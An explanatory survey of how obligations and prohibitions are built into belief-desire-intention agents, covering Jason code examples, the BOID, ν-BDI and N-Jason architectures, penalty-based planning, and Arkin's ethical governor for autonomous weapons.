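# Integrating normative advisors and ethical governors into belief-desire-intention agents

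## Belief-desire-intention agents and the places where norms can enter

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that decides what to do by reasoning over its beliefs about the world, its desires or goals, and the intentions it has already committed to. Researchers developed the model in the 1980s and 1990s for software that has to act on its own in a changing environment. The basic model does not represent an agent's obligations or prohibitions. Some designers add these norms to the agent's own reasoning, while others leave the agent unchanged and put the norms outside it. An ethical governor is an outside component that vetoes, ranks or selects actions on ethical or legal grounds. A normative advisor is a separate agent that keeps a running record of duties and reports changes in them.

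### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The model draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions play a distinct role in practical reasoning and do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, reached a similar position from engineering, using the example of a system that schedules airport landings. The wind changes unpredictably and each reading covers only one spot, so the system needs beliefs, a store of information about the likely state of the world that it updates after each reading. Its desires are its objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and getting the most out of the runway. It may be unable to meet them all.

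Intentions help an agent cope with conditions that change while it is choosing a course of action or carrying one out. An agent that followed decision theory would choose again after every change, which would use up time it needs for acting. A conventional program would run to the end regardless of any change. As a compromise, Rao and Georgeff propose that the agent store its chosen course of action as an intention and reconsider it only when something significant happens.

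The designer decides how firmly an agent holds to its intentions. A "blindly committed" agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent accepts new beliefs and drops commitments accordingly, and an "open-minded" one also lets changed desires undo them. In OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, the agent that sequenced arrivals was single-minded. It kept its schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer make its slot, so a shift in the wind alone did not make it start again. This stability complicates the use of norms, because a duty may arise while the agent is carrying out an intention that it has little reason to reconsider.

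The terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" refer to data structures. A belief, for example, can be a variable or a database entry. Rao and Georgeff argued that all three attitudes are necessary but did not claim that they are sufficient. Sociologists and researchers in distributed artificial intelligence had already questioned whether they are.

### Plans and the reasoning cycle

Rao and Georgeff's full logical theory takes too much computation to run, so practical systems simplify it. Their agents store beliefs as plain facts and choose plans from a library that a programmer wrote beforehand, instead of inventing them. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a plan as a trigger that makes it relevant, a context that must hold before it can start, and a body of actions and subgoals.

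AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, is a small logic-based language for writing belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Jason is an interpreter for an extended version of it. According to *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), Jason added practical features such as communication, a connection to an environment and support for distributing agents over a network. In *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) list other BDI platforms, including Jadex, GOAL, 2APL and SPADE, but describe industrial adoption of agent-oriented programming as still at an early stage.

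The buyer below is written in Jason's notation. It is similar to a marketplace agent in Mohajeri Parizi (2024), *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures*, but simpler. Both agents have two plans for paying a seller.

```
have_money(10).
ordered_from(shop).
lender(bank).

@bill
+invoice(Seller, P) : ordered_from(Seller)
   <- !pay(Seller, P).

@own_funds
+!pay(Seller, P) : have_money(M) & M >= P
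   <- transfer(Seller, P).

@loan
+!pay(Seller, P) : lender(L)
   <- borrow(L, P);
      transfer(Seller, P).
```

The top three lines are beliefs. Each plan has a label after the `@`, followed by its trigger, its context after the colon, and its body after the arrow. A plus sign marks something new, an exclamation mark marks a goal, and capitalised words are variables. The plans `own_funds` and `loan` serve the same goal.

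Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, set out exactly what an AgentSpeak interpreter does with such a program. It processes a message, selects an event, finds the relevant plans, keeps the applicable ones, selects one of those, adds it to the intentions, selects an intention, executes one step of it, and clears away whatever has finished. They define relevance and applicability as follows:

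```
RelPlans(ps, te) = { (p, θ) : p ∈ ps and {te} ⊨ TrEv(p)θ }
AppPlans(bs, R)  = { (p, θ'∘θ) : (p, θ) ∈ R and bs ⊨ Ctxt(p)θθ' }
```

Here *ps* is the plan library, *te* the event, *bs* the beliefs and *R* the set of relevant plans. The symbol ⊨ means "has as a logical consequence", and θ is a substitution that fills in variables. A plan is relevant if its trigger matches the event, and applicable if its context also follows from the agent's beliefs.

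Suppose the shop sends an invoice for 5. The new belief raises the event `+invoice(shop, 5)`. Only the plan `bill` matches this event, and its context holds because the agent believes it ordered from the shop. The plan becomes a new intention. Its only step is the goal `!pay(shop, 5)`, so the interpreter posts that goal as a new event and suspends the intention until a plan achieves it.

On the next pass the interpreter selects the new event. Both payment plans are relevant, and both are applicable because the agent has 10, needs only 5, and knows a lender. A selection function supplied by the programmer picks one. If it picks `own_funds`, the interpreter places that plan on top of the suspended intention, executes `transfer(shop, 5)`, and then removes the finished plan, the achieved goal and the whole intention, in that order. If the agent had only 3, only `loan` would be applicable, and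 if it also knew no lender, the goal would fail. The programmer also supplies the functions that select events and intentions, so there are three points in an AgentSpeak agent's cycle where the programmer has to decide what takes priority.

### Kinds of norm

A regulative norm, such as a traffic rule, obliges, permits or forbids behaviour that exists independently of the norm. A constitutive norm makes one thing count as another, and so creates something that would not exist without it, such as marriage or legal tender. Mohajeri Parizi gives the example of an auction, where raising a hand counts as a bid. The buyer also depends on a constitutive norm, because its `transfer` action only moves money between accounts, and a further rule must make that transfer count as payment of a debt.

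Definitions of regulative norms vary in detail. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, define a norm by five entries: its type (obligation or prohibition), the action that activates it, the action it targets, a deadline and a penalty. Once the activating action is complete, an obligation requires the agent to perform the target action before the deadline, and a prohibition requires it to refrain until then. An agent that does otherwise violates the norm. In their disaster-relief scenario, detecting earthquake shocks activates a 3-time-unit prohibition on building a shelter, with a penalty of 5 for violating it. Viana, Lucena and Alencar (2021), in *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language*, also include an addressee, which can be a role or a named agent, an expiry condition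 and possible rewards.

Shams and colleagues do not record permissions separately, because they treat everything as permitted unless a norm prohibits it. Many access-control systems use the opposite default and refuse anything that nobody has authorised. The choice of default matters most in cases the rule-writers did not anticipate.

Obligations and prohibitions, on this account, describe the position of one party, but much of law concerns relations between two. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) analysed legal positions in pairs, with each pair describing one relation from both sides. If the buyer has a duty to pay the shop 5, the shop has a claim against the buyer for 5. A power is the ability to change someone's legal position. Its counterpart is a liability, which here means being open to such a change and does not imply fault. When a shop makes an offer, the buyer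 gains the power to accept it, and the shop has a liability because the buyer's acceptance would bind it. Acceptance creates a duty for the buyer to pay and a duty for the shop to deliver.

Hohfeld's scheme also includes the privilege, which comes close to the everyday idea of permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a privilege to do something as having no duty not to do it. Someone can have a power without the privilege to use it. For example, a sales agent told not to sell below a certain price may still be able to bind the owner by doing so. The sale is then valid, but the agent has breached a duty. A program that stores only a list of allowed actions cannot represent that outcome.

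### Preventing violations and responding to them

Shams and colleagues distinguish two ways of making norms effective. Under regimentation, norms are hard constraints that the agent cannot break. Under enforcement, they are soft constraints, and the agent may comply for a reward or break them at the risk of punishment. Regimentation guarantees compliance but takes the decision away from the agent, which may have good reason to deviate. In their own system, the agent adds up the value of the goals a plan achieves, subtracts the penalties for the norms it violates, and picks a plan with the highest total. In the disaster scenario, setting up a survivors' camp is worth 18 and breaking the shelter rule once carries a penalty of 5, so a plan that did both would still gain 13. Shams and colleagues defend such violations when compliance would block an important goal or a more important norm. However,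 the agent's choices are only as good as the values it is given, and if a penalty is set too low, the agent may break the norm when it should comply.

Blocking actions also works better for prohibitions than for obligations, because an agent violates an obligation by doing nothing. Kampik and colleagues describe a vaccination centre with a cold store that releases batches only when a request satisfies its policies. A lock can enforce that rule, but it can't ensure that the doses are used within the limited time after they thaw. Preventing violations of an obligation requires giving the agent a goal or having something else act in its place.

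Enforcement after the fact needs someone to notice the violation. Mohajeri Parizi suggests adding to the marketplace a market authority, an agent that warns buyers who refuse to pay and bans those who persist. He argues that systems involving people and institutions cannot be made fully compliant by design, since some participants will not comply and some rules only prescribe what should happen after an action.

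### Where a norm can act on the buyer

Suppose two norms apply to the buyer: it must pay for its order by a certain date, and it must not borrow to do so.

The duty to pay can enter when the agent adopts a goal. A programmer could add a plan that responds to a new duty by adopting `!pay`, much as `bill` responds to an invoice. However, Bordini and colleagues point out that a plan triggered by a change of belief starts an intention with no explicit goal attached, so only the designer knows its purpose. A norm about goals would therefore have nothing to match in the intention that `bill` starts until `!pay` appears. They propose that every plan should name the goal it serves and contain any reactions that belong to it, and they have implemented this in extended versions of Jason and another language, ASTRA.

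The ban on borrowing bears more directly on the choice of plan. The designer could regiment the ban by adding a condition to the context of `loan` that makes the plan inapplicable while the ban is in force. The goal of paying would then fail if the agent were short of money. Alternatively, the selection function could rank `loan` below `own_funds` but still choose it when no other plan is applicable, which leaves a violation possible. Architectures such as BOID go further and change the reasoning cycle so that obligations compete with desires. Whichever method the designer uses, an AgentSpeak interpreter chooses a plan for a subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal. If `loan` contained the subgoal `!find_money` instead of the action `borrow`, the ban would have to apply again when the interpreter chose a plan for `!find_money`.

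Scheduling affects whether an agent meets the deadline. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) describes how each cycle in Jason deals with a single event and executes a single action. A buyer with many intentions could choose a lawful way to pay and still pay late, because the function that selects intentions kept selecting other ones. Jason also lets programmers mark a plan as "atomic", which means that no other intention runs until the plan has finished, even if an urgent duty arrives in the meantime.

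An ethical governor could also check each action after the agent chooses it and before the agent performs it. The interpreter places chosen actions in a set for the agent's effectors to carry out, and the governor could inspect them there. If it receives only the action, it cannot detect whether the money was borrowed, because both payment plans end in `transfer(shop, 5)`. To enforce the ban, the governor would have to stop `borrow` one step earlier or be told which plan the action came from.

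Finally, the norms can sit in a separate agent, such as a normative advisor, that sends messages to the buyer. The buyer's reasoning cycle does not need to change, because it already begins by processing messages. The norms' effect depends on the buyer's plans, which determine whether it acts on a message or ignores it.

### Asking for advice and being told of a change

An outside component can inform the buyer by answering a query, such as whether borrowing is permitted, or by sending a notification of a change, such as a new duty to pay. Vieira and colleagues' communication rules for AgentSpeak treat queries and notifications quite differently.

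When an agent sends an "ask" message, the interpreter suspends the intention that sent it until a reply arrives, so the plan's next step cannot run too early. The agent's other intentions continue. The reply goes into the belief base, labelled with the sender's name, and the plan then has to look it up. If the other agent has crashed, the intention may stay suspended indefinitely unless the underlying system intervenes, for example by making the intention fail after a time limit. A negative reply to a yes-or-no question means only that the other agent does not hold the belief. If the buyer asks whether it is permitted to borrow, "no" may therefore mean that borrowing is forbidden or that the other agent has no information about it.

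A notification arrives as an unrequested "tell" message. The receiver first checks whether it accepts this kind of message from this sender, and discards the message if it does not. Otherwise it adds the content to its beliefs and raises an event, which waits with the others to be processed. If no plan matches the event, the interpreter drops the event, but the belief remains. A buyer with no plan for `+duty_to_pay` would thus hold a correct belief about its debt but not act on it.

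Queries suit questions the agent knows it has to ask, such as whether it may take its next step. They are less useful for duties that arise from someone else's actions, because nothing prompts the agent to ask at the right moment. Notifications provide that prompt, but they can arrive after the agent has already acted. The answer to a query can also go out of date if the norm changes before the agent acts. Mohajeri Parizi's advisor supports both queries and notifications. One rule in its script answers whether an action is permitted, and others tell the buyer whenever a duty begins or ends.

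## Building norms into the agent's own reasoning

A designer can give a BDI agent norms by writing them in the agent's programming language or by changing the interpreter that runs the agent. The first option needs no new software. Changing the interpreter can do more, because norms can then affect how the agent forms goals, compares plans and chooses which intentions to run first.

### Norms as ordinary beliefs and plans

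In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues turn each norm into a goal with its own plans, which an unmodified Jason agent can run. Their example is an agent that has to get to work and can walk if the distance is short, share a ride, drive if it has a car, or take public transport. Public transport passengers must have a ticket or pay a fine, and an agent whose plan for taking it has no step for buying a ticket would break the rule without knowing it.

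To make the agent aware of the rule, the programmer writes a goal for the norm and gives it three plans: ride without a ticket, buy one, or do nothing because the rule does not apply to the agent. The programmer then adds a line that posts this goal to the public transport plan, at a point where the agent can still comply. If only the station sells tickets, for example, the line has to come after the step that takes the agent there.

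The programmer also labels each plan with "valuings", which are properties such as speed and cost. In the example, sharing a ride costs 3, driving costs 2 and a ticket costs 1. Riding without a ticket costs 1.5, an estimate that reflects the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. The programmer then writes rules stating which valuings the agent prefers. An extra context condition makes a plan applicable only if no other applicable plan for the same goal has a preferred valuing.

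The public transport plan inherits the valuings of the norm's plans, so the norm can also change how the agent travels. The agent prefers faster options and, among equally fast ones, cheaper ones. If it values sustainability, it counts public transport as one step faster, and therefore as fast as driving. A multiplier represents the agent's attitude to spending that serves the public good. With a multiplier of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5, which is less than the expected fine, so the agent buys it. With a multiplier of 2, the ticket counts as 2 and the agent knowingly travels without one. If driving costs less than both the ticket and the expected fine, the agent drives, although it would have taken public transport if it hadn't known about the norm.

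The outcome depends on which valuings the preferences compare. Winikoff and colleagues also label fare-dodging with a loss of reputation, but the preferences in the example use only speed, cost and sustainability, so the loss of reputation does not affect the decision.

Prohibitions need a different pattern. The programmer takes the forbidden action out of the original plan, puts it in the norm's "violate" plan and leaves the "conform" plan empty. This works for Winikoff and colleagues' example of a ban on phone calls, because an agent can skip a call and carry on with its journey. It works less well for the marketplace buyer that must not borrow:

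```
@loan
+!pay(Seller, P) : lender(L)
   <- !borrowing_ban(L, P);
      transfer(Seller, P).

@violate
+!borrowing_ban(L, P) : best(ban, violate)
   <- borrow(L, P).

@conform
+!borrowing_ban(L, P) : best(ban, conform)
   <- true.
```

If the buyer conforms, it skips the loan and then tries to transfer money it does not have. The designer would have to make the `conform` plan fail, so that `loan` fails before it reaches the transfer.

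Bans on states of affairs are harder still. To avoid being on a train without a ticket, an agent has to predict which actions would put it in that position, and BDI platforms do not provide this look-ahead. Winikoff and colleagues suggest banning the action that leads to the state, in this case boarding without a ticket. They say this often works but is not equivalent to banning the state itself.

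The approach makes it easy for a programmer to add norms. To cover passengers with concession cards, Winikoff and colleagues wrote a new goal with four plans, extended the link and changed the definition of a paying passenger, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. However, an agent that learned of a new norm while running would need new plans at that moment, and they leave this problem to future work. They have also not yet measured how much the extra reasoning slows the agent down.

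### Obligations that compete with desires

The BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires) architecture changes how an agent forms its goals. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) gives each of the four its own component, made up of conditional rules. In the obligations component, the rule *a* ↪ *w* means that *w* is obligatory if *a* holds. In the desires component, the same rule means that the agent wants *w* if *a* holds.

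The agent starts from a set of observations, *W*, that no rule can override. It then builds an "extension" *E*, a set of formulas that grows by one rule at a time:

```
E(0)   = W
E(i+1) = Th( E(i) ∪ {w} )
         where a ↪ w is the applicable rule with the lowest ρ

a ↪ w is applicable to E  if  a ∈ E  and  ¬w ∉ E
```

*Th* adds everything that follows logically, and ρ gives each rule a unique number, with lower numbers taking priority. When no rule adds anything new, the agent stops and passes the result to a planner. An implementation must also skip rules whose conclusions are already in the extension, a condition the formal definition omits. Otherwise, the rule with the lowest number would apply forever.

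Each time the agent applies an obligation, intention or desire, it returns to its belief rules to work out the consequences, which can trigger further rules. For example, an obligation to help the neighbours may lead to an obligation to tell them that help is coming.

The order of the four components determines the type of agent. There are 24 possible orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six in which beliefs come first, because an agent whose desires override its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. They write each order as a string, so a BIOD agent puts beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. "Social" agents put obligations before desires, and "selfish" agents do the reverse. "Simple-minded" agents put their existing intentions before both.

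One of the conflicts in the paper concerns someone who wants to smoke in an office where smoking is not allowed. It can be written as follows:

```
W:  in_office
B:  in_office        ↪  no_smoking_area
O:  no_smoking_area  ↪  ¬smoke
D:  in_office        ↪  smoke
```

Every realistic agent first applies the belief rule and concludes that it is in a no-smoking area. Both the obligation and the desire are then applicable. A social agent applies the obligation first and adds ¬*smoke* to its extension. This blocks the desire, whose conclusion would contradict ¬*smoke*. A selfish agent with the same rules applies the desire first and adds *smoke*, which blocks the obligation, so it ends up with the opposite goal.

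Suppose the agent had also already formed an intention to smoke in the office. The results then depend on where intentions come in the order:

| Order | Type | No earlier intention | Earlier intention to smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Social, simple-minded | Does not smoke | Smokes |
| BOID | Social, obligations before intentions | Does not smoke | Does not smoke |
| BIDO | Selfish, simple-minded | Smokes | Smokes |

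Even a social agent can therefore violate an obligation because it had already decided to do something else. Broersen and colleagues accept this result, since intentions are meant to make behaviour stable.

A more serious limitation is that an agent type ranks whole components. In a social agent, every obligation outranks every desire, so a trivial obligation overrides even the agent's strongest desire. A selfish agent has the opposite problem and will violate an important obligation to satisfy a weak desire.

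Some conflicts also require the agent to compare complete outcomes. Broersen and colleagues take an example from earlier work by Frank Dignum and others, in which Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris. If Al decides not to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. This duty arises only once Al decides, but it should influence his decision, because the task may be trivial while failing to tell Bob would make Al look unreliable. A fuller version of BOID therefore builds several extensions and selects one. Broersen and colleagues list possible selection methods, including a random choice, but say all have drawbacks and leave the question to further research.

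Broersen and colleagues built a prototype of BOID in the logic programming language Prolog. Users could run the paper's examples on it with different agent types, but Broersen and colleagues did not report any performance measurements. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues write in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* that few practical systems have used BOID because it lacks a robust implementation, more expressive rules require more computation, and it is hard to predict how a large set of rules will interact. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) present a successor intended to make explicit why an agent adopts a goal and ranks it above others.

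Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002), in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, point out that most BDI models include either desires or goals, and so give little attention to how desires become goals. Their B-DOING architecture represents desires, obligations and norms explicitly and keeps all three distinct from the goals an agent forms from them.

*Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, presents n-BDI, a multi-context system that holds beliefs, desires, intentions and norms in separate logical contexts. Bridge rules carry conclusions between contexts. The agent considers how well a norm coheres with its other attitudes when deciding whether to comply. Criado and others later added numerical values for uncertainty and for a norm's importance in a given context. Meneguzzi and colleagues call that proposal very expressive but warn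 that designers would struggle to set the numbers and that their combined effect may be unpredictable.

### Adding, suppressing and ranking plans

BOID produces goals, and a planner then works out how to achieve them. Most BDI agents already have a library of plans, so a norm can instead influence which plan the agent uses.

Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck took this approach in 2009 with Normative AgentSpeak(L), an interpreter that edits the agent's plan library. As Meneguzzi and colleagues describe it, norms reach the agent as ordinary perceptions, which it can ignore or process. It processes a prohibition by suppressing the plans that would violate it, and an obligation by adding a plan that would fulfil it. These changes depend on the conditions under which the norm begins and expires. For example, a buyer that accepted a ban on borrowing could not use its `loan` plan while the ban was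 in force.

This method is simple, and the system has an open-source implementation. However, Winikoff and colleagues note that it does not let an agent choose to violate a norm. The norms are also coarse, since each can apply only to one instance of a plan or to all of them. A ban on borrowing more than 100 would require either a separate norm for every forbidden amount or a ban on all loans.

The ν-BDI architecture deals with this problem by attaching constraints to norms. In an emergency scenario, *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos et al., 2012) defines an obligation to reroute traffic away from an area *X* through another area *Z*, where *Z* must lie between *X* + 1 and *X* + 3. The interpreter adds this constraint as an annotation to each plan step the norm covers. When the agent considers a plan with particular values, it checks them against the annotations, so it can reject one use of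 a plan and allow another. For example, a buyer could keep `loan` for small amounts.

The number of checks is at most the number of plans times the number of steps in the longest plan times the number of active norms. With 50 plans of up to 10 steps and 20 active norms, the maximum is 10,000 checks. The 2012 algorithm also handles prohibitions incorrectly. It negates each part of a constraint separately and then requires all the negated parts to hold. For a ban on areas 3 to 6, the agent would need an area numbered both below 3 and above 6, which is impossible, so it would reject every plan with a step that the ban covers. A correct version would accept areas that meet either condition.

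The 2015 version of ν-BDI simulates each plan before the agent commits to it. The agent applies the expected effects of each action to a copy of its beliefs, updates the norms that are in force after each step, and counts how many norms the plan fulfils and violates. It then scores the plan much as Shams and colleagues' agent does, but with added credit for the norms it fulfils:

```
utility(p) = base(p) + f × w_f − v × w_v
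```

Here *base(p)* is the value of the goals that plan *p* achieves, *f* is the number of norms it fulfils, and *v* is the number it violates. The weights *w_f* and *w_v* determine how much each fulfilment and violation counts. The agent adopts a plan with the highest score.

Meneguzzi and colleagues illustrate this with a flood. Their plan isolates a high-risk area, evacuates the people there to a second area, and sends emergency services in from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires the emergency services to come from nearby. Area 1 is at high risk and areas 2 to 5 are not, and the plan requires the services to come from a higher-numbered area than the one receiving the evacuees. This leaves six options, which the agent scores with a base utility of 0 and both weights set to 1:

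| Evacuate to | Services from | Safe-area prohibition | Nearby-services obligation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | Complied with | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Complied with | Violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Complied with | Violated | 0 |

Area 2 is safe when the agent starts to choose a plan. It becomes unsafe only because the plan's first action isolates area 1, which is next to it. The simulation reveals this before anyone has moved, whereas an agent that checked only the norms already in force would miss it.

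The agent correctly picks the fourth option, but the lower scores are less convincing. Four options score 0, so moving people into an unsafe area ranks equally with sending help from slightly too far away. Changing the two weights would not separate these options, because each fulfils one norm and violates another, and the formula applies the same weights to every norm. If the fourth option were unavailable, the agent would have no reason to prefer the safer ones. A designer could avoid this by giving each norm its own weight.

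Meneguzzi and colleagues also describe a stricter setting in which the base utilities and the fulfilment weight are all 0. Any violation then makes a plan's score negative, and the agent can discard the plan immediately. This amounts to regimenting every violation the agent can foresee, and it removes the agent's freedom to break norms, which ν-BDI was designed to allow.

The simulation relies on an accurate description of what each action does, which most BDI interpreters lack, and it assumes that actions always succeed. The six scores are the only quantitative results in the paper. Meneguzzi and colleagues say that they tested the system on an evacuation scenario and that the computational overhead of its reasoning stays within reasonable bounds, but they report no running times. They leave a detailed analysis of the added complexity to future work.

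Newer work on penalties treats some violations as worse than others. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) use answer set programming, a type of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. Unlike a BDI agent with a plan library, their agent composes its own plans, but it faces the same choice between compliance and other goals. Its policies classify actions as explicitly permitted, explicitly prohibited, or neither.

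The agent builds on a 2023 system by Harders and Inclezan with several "behavior modes". In the Safe mode, an agent favours plans with the highest share of explicitly permitted actions. In the Normal mode, it looks for the shortest plan first and considers explicit permission second. Neither mode allows prohibited actions. In the Risky mode, the agent ignores the policies and picks the shortest plan.

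Tummala and Inclezan show what this misses with the example of a self-driving car travelling between two points in a small street grid. One route takes it past pedestrians who are crossing, and possibly through a red light. Another uses a street marked "Do not enter" and ends on a road with a 45 mph limit, where the car can drive at 45 or 65. All three plans have four steps, so the Risky mode treats them as equivalent.

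Their new system gives most of its rules a penalty of 1 to 3 points. Entering the forbidden street adds 3 points and driving 20 miles per hour over the limit adds another 3, so the agent can now tell that driving at 45 is better than driving at 65. Failing to stop for the pedestrians also adds 3 points. If the traffic light were green, that route would tie with the slower trip through the forbidden street, although it is far more dangerous. Tummala and Inclezan present the scale only as an illustration and say the pedestrian penalty in particular needs refining. They expect experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set the values in practice.

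The implementation includes the penalties, the planner, and an automatic translation of policies into answer set programs. In experiments in two domains, the agent produced better plans than the 2023 system. In the traffic domain, it chose the best driving speed and avoided actions that could harm people. It also needed less computation in some cases.

Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose agents whose goals, plans and actions are all checked against norms. These BDIM-SE agents combine beliefs, desires, intentions and memory with a large language model, and are meant to work alongside human developers. A "normative reasoner" would first check the agent's goals, and the agent would reject or revise any that involved storing user input in breach of a privacy rule. The reasoner would then filter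 plans, for example removing one that writes secret access keys directly into the code. Finally, it would monitor actions. If a misconfigured logging tool recorded users' IP addresses, the agent would detect the violation and redact the data.

The last check handles violations caused by an unexpected effect of a compliant plan, which ν-BDI's simulation cannot do, but it repairs them after they have happened. Dam and colleagues have implemented the core of the agent in AgentSpeak and connected it to a language model, but they leave the normative reasoning, including these checks, and experiments to measure its value for future work.

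### Norms as events with deadlines and priorities

*Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) presents N-Jason, an extension of Jason that addresses two weaknesses. An ordinary Jason agent may act on a duty too late, and it ignores notices that match none of its plans.

In N-Jason, an obligation reaches the agent as a perception with three parts: the event the agent has to bring about, a deadline, and a term for what happens if it fails. The last term also indicates how serious a violation would be, and the agent uses it as a priority. Suppose the buyer perceives `obl(pay(shop, 5), 10, 8)`, which obliges it to pay the shop 5 by time 10 with a priority of 8. The buyer has no plan triggered by `+obl(...)`, so N-Jason runs a procedure called event reconsideration:

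1. It extracts the obliged event, the deadline and the priority from the obligation.
2. It combines them into a new goal, `+!pay(shop, 5)[deadline(10), priority(8)]`.
3. It searches the plan library for plans that are relevant to this goal.
4. If it finds any, it adds the obligation to the agent's events as a goal to achieve.

The buyer has two relevant plans, `own_funds` and `loan`, so it can act on a duty that its programmer did not anticipate. A second procedure, option reconsideration, then selects a plan whose context holds. If the norm is a prohibition, N-Jason puts the forbidden event in a separate store and checks that store when scheduling.

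Event reconsideration works only when the wording of the norm matches the agent's goals. If the obligation referred to `settle_debt(shop, 5)`, the search would find no relevant plan, even though the buyer knows how to pay. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting behaviour may surprise the programmer, because the agent uses plans in response to norms that the programmer had not considered. By comparison, JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason with a model of organisations, prompts the agent when it has a new obligation but provides no mechanism for reasoning about it, according to Winikoff and colleagues.

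After choosing its plans, the agent has to decide which intentions to run. N-Jason's scheduler adapts one from an earlier language, AgentSpeak(RT), and takes its test of feasibility from N-2APL, a norm-aware language that Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan presented in 2012. An intention is feasible if it can finish before its deadline:

```
ne + et − ex ≤ dl
```

Here *ne* is when the intention will next run, *et* the total time it needs, *ex* the time it has already run and *dl* its deadline. An intention that needs 6 units, has already run for 2 and can resume at time 10 will finish at time 14, so it is feasible with a deadline of 15 but not 13.

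The scheduler goes through the intentions from the highest priority to the lowest. It keeps each one that it can fit in alongside those it has already kept, and drops the rest. It then sorts the remaining intentions by deadline. Suppose the buyer has three intentions at time 0 and runs them one at a time:

| Intention | Priority | Time needed | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the shop | 8 | 4 | 10 | Kept, runs second, ends at 9 |
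| Collect a parcel | 5 | 5 | 8 | Kept, runs first, ends at 5 |
| Compare prices | 2 | 4 | 12 | Dropped, would end at 13 |

The payment has the highest priority, but the parcel comes first because its deadline is earlier. The agent uses priority to decide which intentions to keep and deadlines to order them.

The scheduler also compares each intention with the stored prohibitions. It keeps a prohibited intention only if its priority is higher than the prohibition's, so an agent can violate a prohibition for something more important. However, the published test compares a prohibition with an intention as a whole, so a prohibition on `borrow` would not obviously match the buyer's intention to pay, even if the plan for paying included a loan.

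N-2APL is designed for agents that cannot achieve all their goals and respect all their norms in the time available. It weighs the priority of each goal against the priority of the sanctions for violating norms. According to Winikoff and colleagues, it assumes that doing one higher-priority thing matters more than doing any number of lower-priority things. This rule makes decisions quick because the agent does not have to compare every combination of tasks, but it also means that one demanding duty can displace ten others that matter almost as much. ν-BDI's scoring would instead add together the importance of those ten duties.

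Both languages require a duration for each plan. N-2APL treats it as fixed and known in advance, and N-Jason programmers write it in the plan's label. If a bank takes longer than expected to process a transfer, the buyer may accept a schedule that it cannot keep. Meneguzzi and colleagues add that N-2APL does not handle conditional obligations or allow prohibitions to have deadlines. N-2APL also selects plans by their deadlines and priorities without simulating their effects, so it would not detect that isolating one flooded area makes the next one unsafe.

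N-Jason drops an intention that cannot meet its deadline, even if the intention came from an obligation. Lee and colleagues planned to add a way to detect these cases so that they could be reported to whoever enforces the norms. Without it, the buyer could abandon its duty to pay and no one would know until the deadline had passed. Their paper sets out the algorithms but reports no experiments.

N-Jason receives its obligations and prohibitions from an external institution and decides only how to respond to them, whereas BOID, ν-BDI and the plain Jason method store the norms inside the agent, which has to work out when each one applies. The institution can therefore issue a new obligation without anyone rewriting the N-Jason agent, if the agent already has a relevant plan. Whether the agent complies still depends on its scheduler, which the institution does not control.

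## Ethical governors: a separate layer that checks proposed actions

An ethical governor can stop an action before the agent performs it, so it does not rely on the agent's own scheduler to respect a norm. Dennis calls such designs "constraint-based" in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. They put ethical reasoning in a separate sub-system, on the assumption that only some of a system's reasoning involves ethics. "Global" designs, by contrast, treat every decision as an ethical one.

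### Arkin's governor for autonomous weapons

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces the first implementation of machine ethics to Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2009 the group built a governor for autonomous weapons, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits.

The governor has four inputs: the action that the robot's controller proposes, the robot's sensor data, outside intelligence, and a set of constraints. The constraints are prohibitions and obligations written in logic. Long-term memory holds those from the laws of war, and short-term memory holds those from the current mission's rules of engagement. One prohibition applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark.

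The first part of the governor, the evidential reasoning process, turns the incoming data into logical statements, such as "target within kill zone". The second part compares these statements with the constraints:

1. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the use of lethal force.
2. If no obligation requires lethal force, the governor also blocks it.
3. Otherwise, it searches for a weapon and release position that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage. It blocks the attack if the damage would exceed the limit for a target of that military importance.

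The governor either permits the attack, possibly with a different weapon or release position from the one proposed, or vetoes it. After a veto, the robot resumes its mission, and the governor reports which constraint caused the veto to the robot's planner and human operator. Step 2 reverses Shams and colleagues' default, because the absence of a prohibition is not enough to permit an attack.

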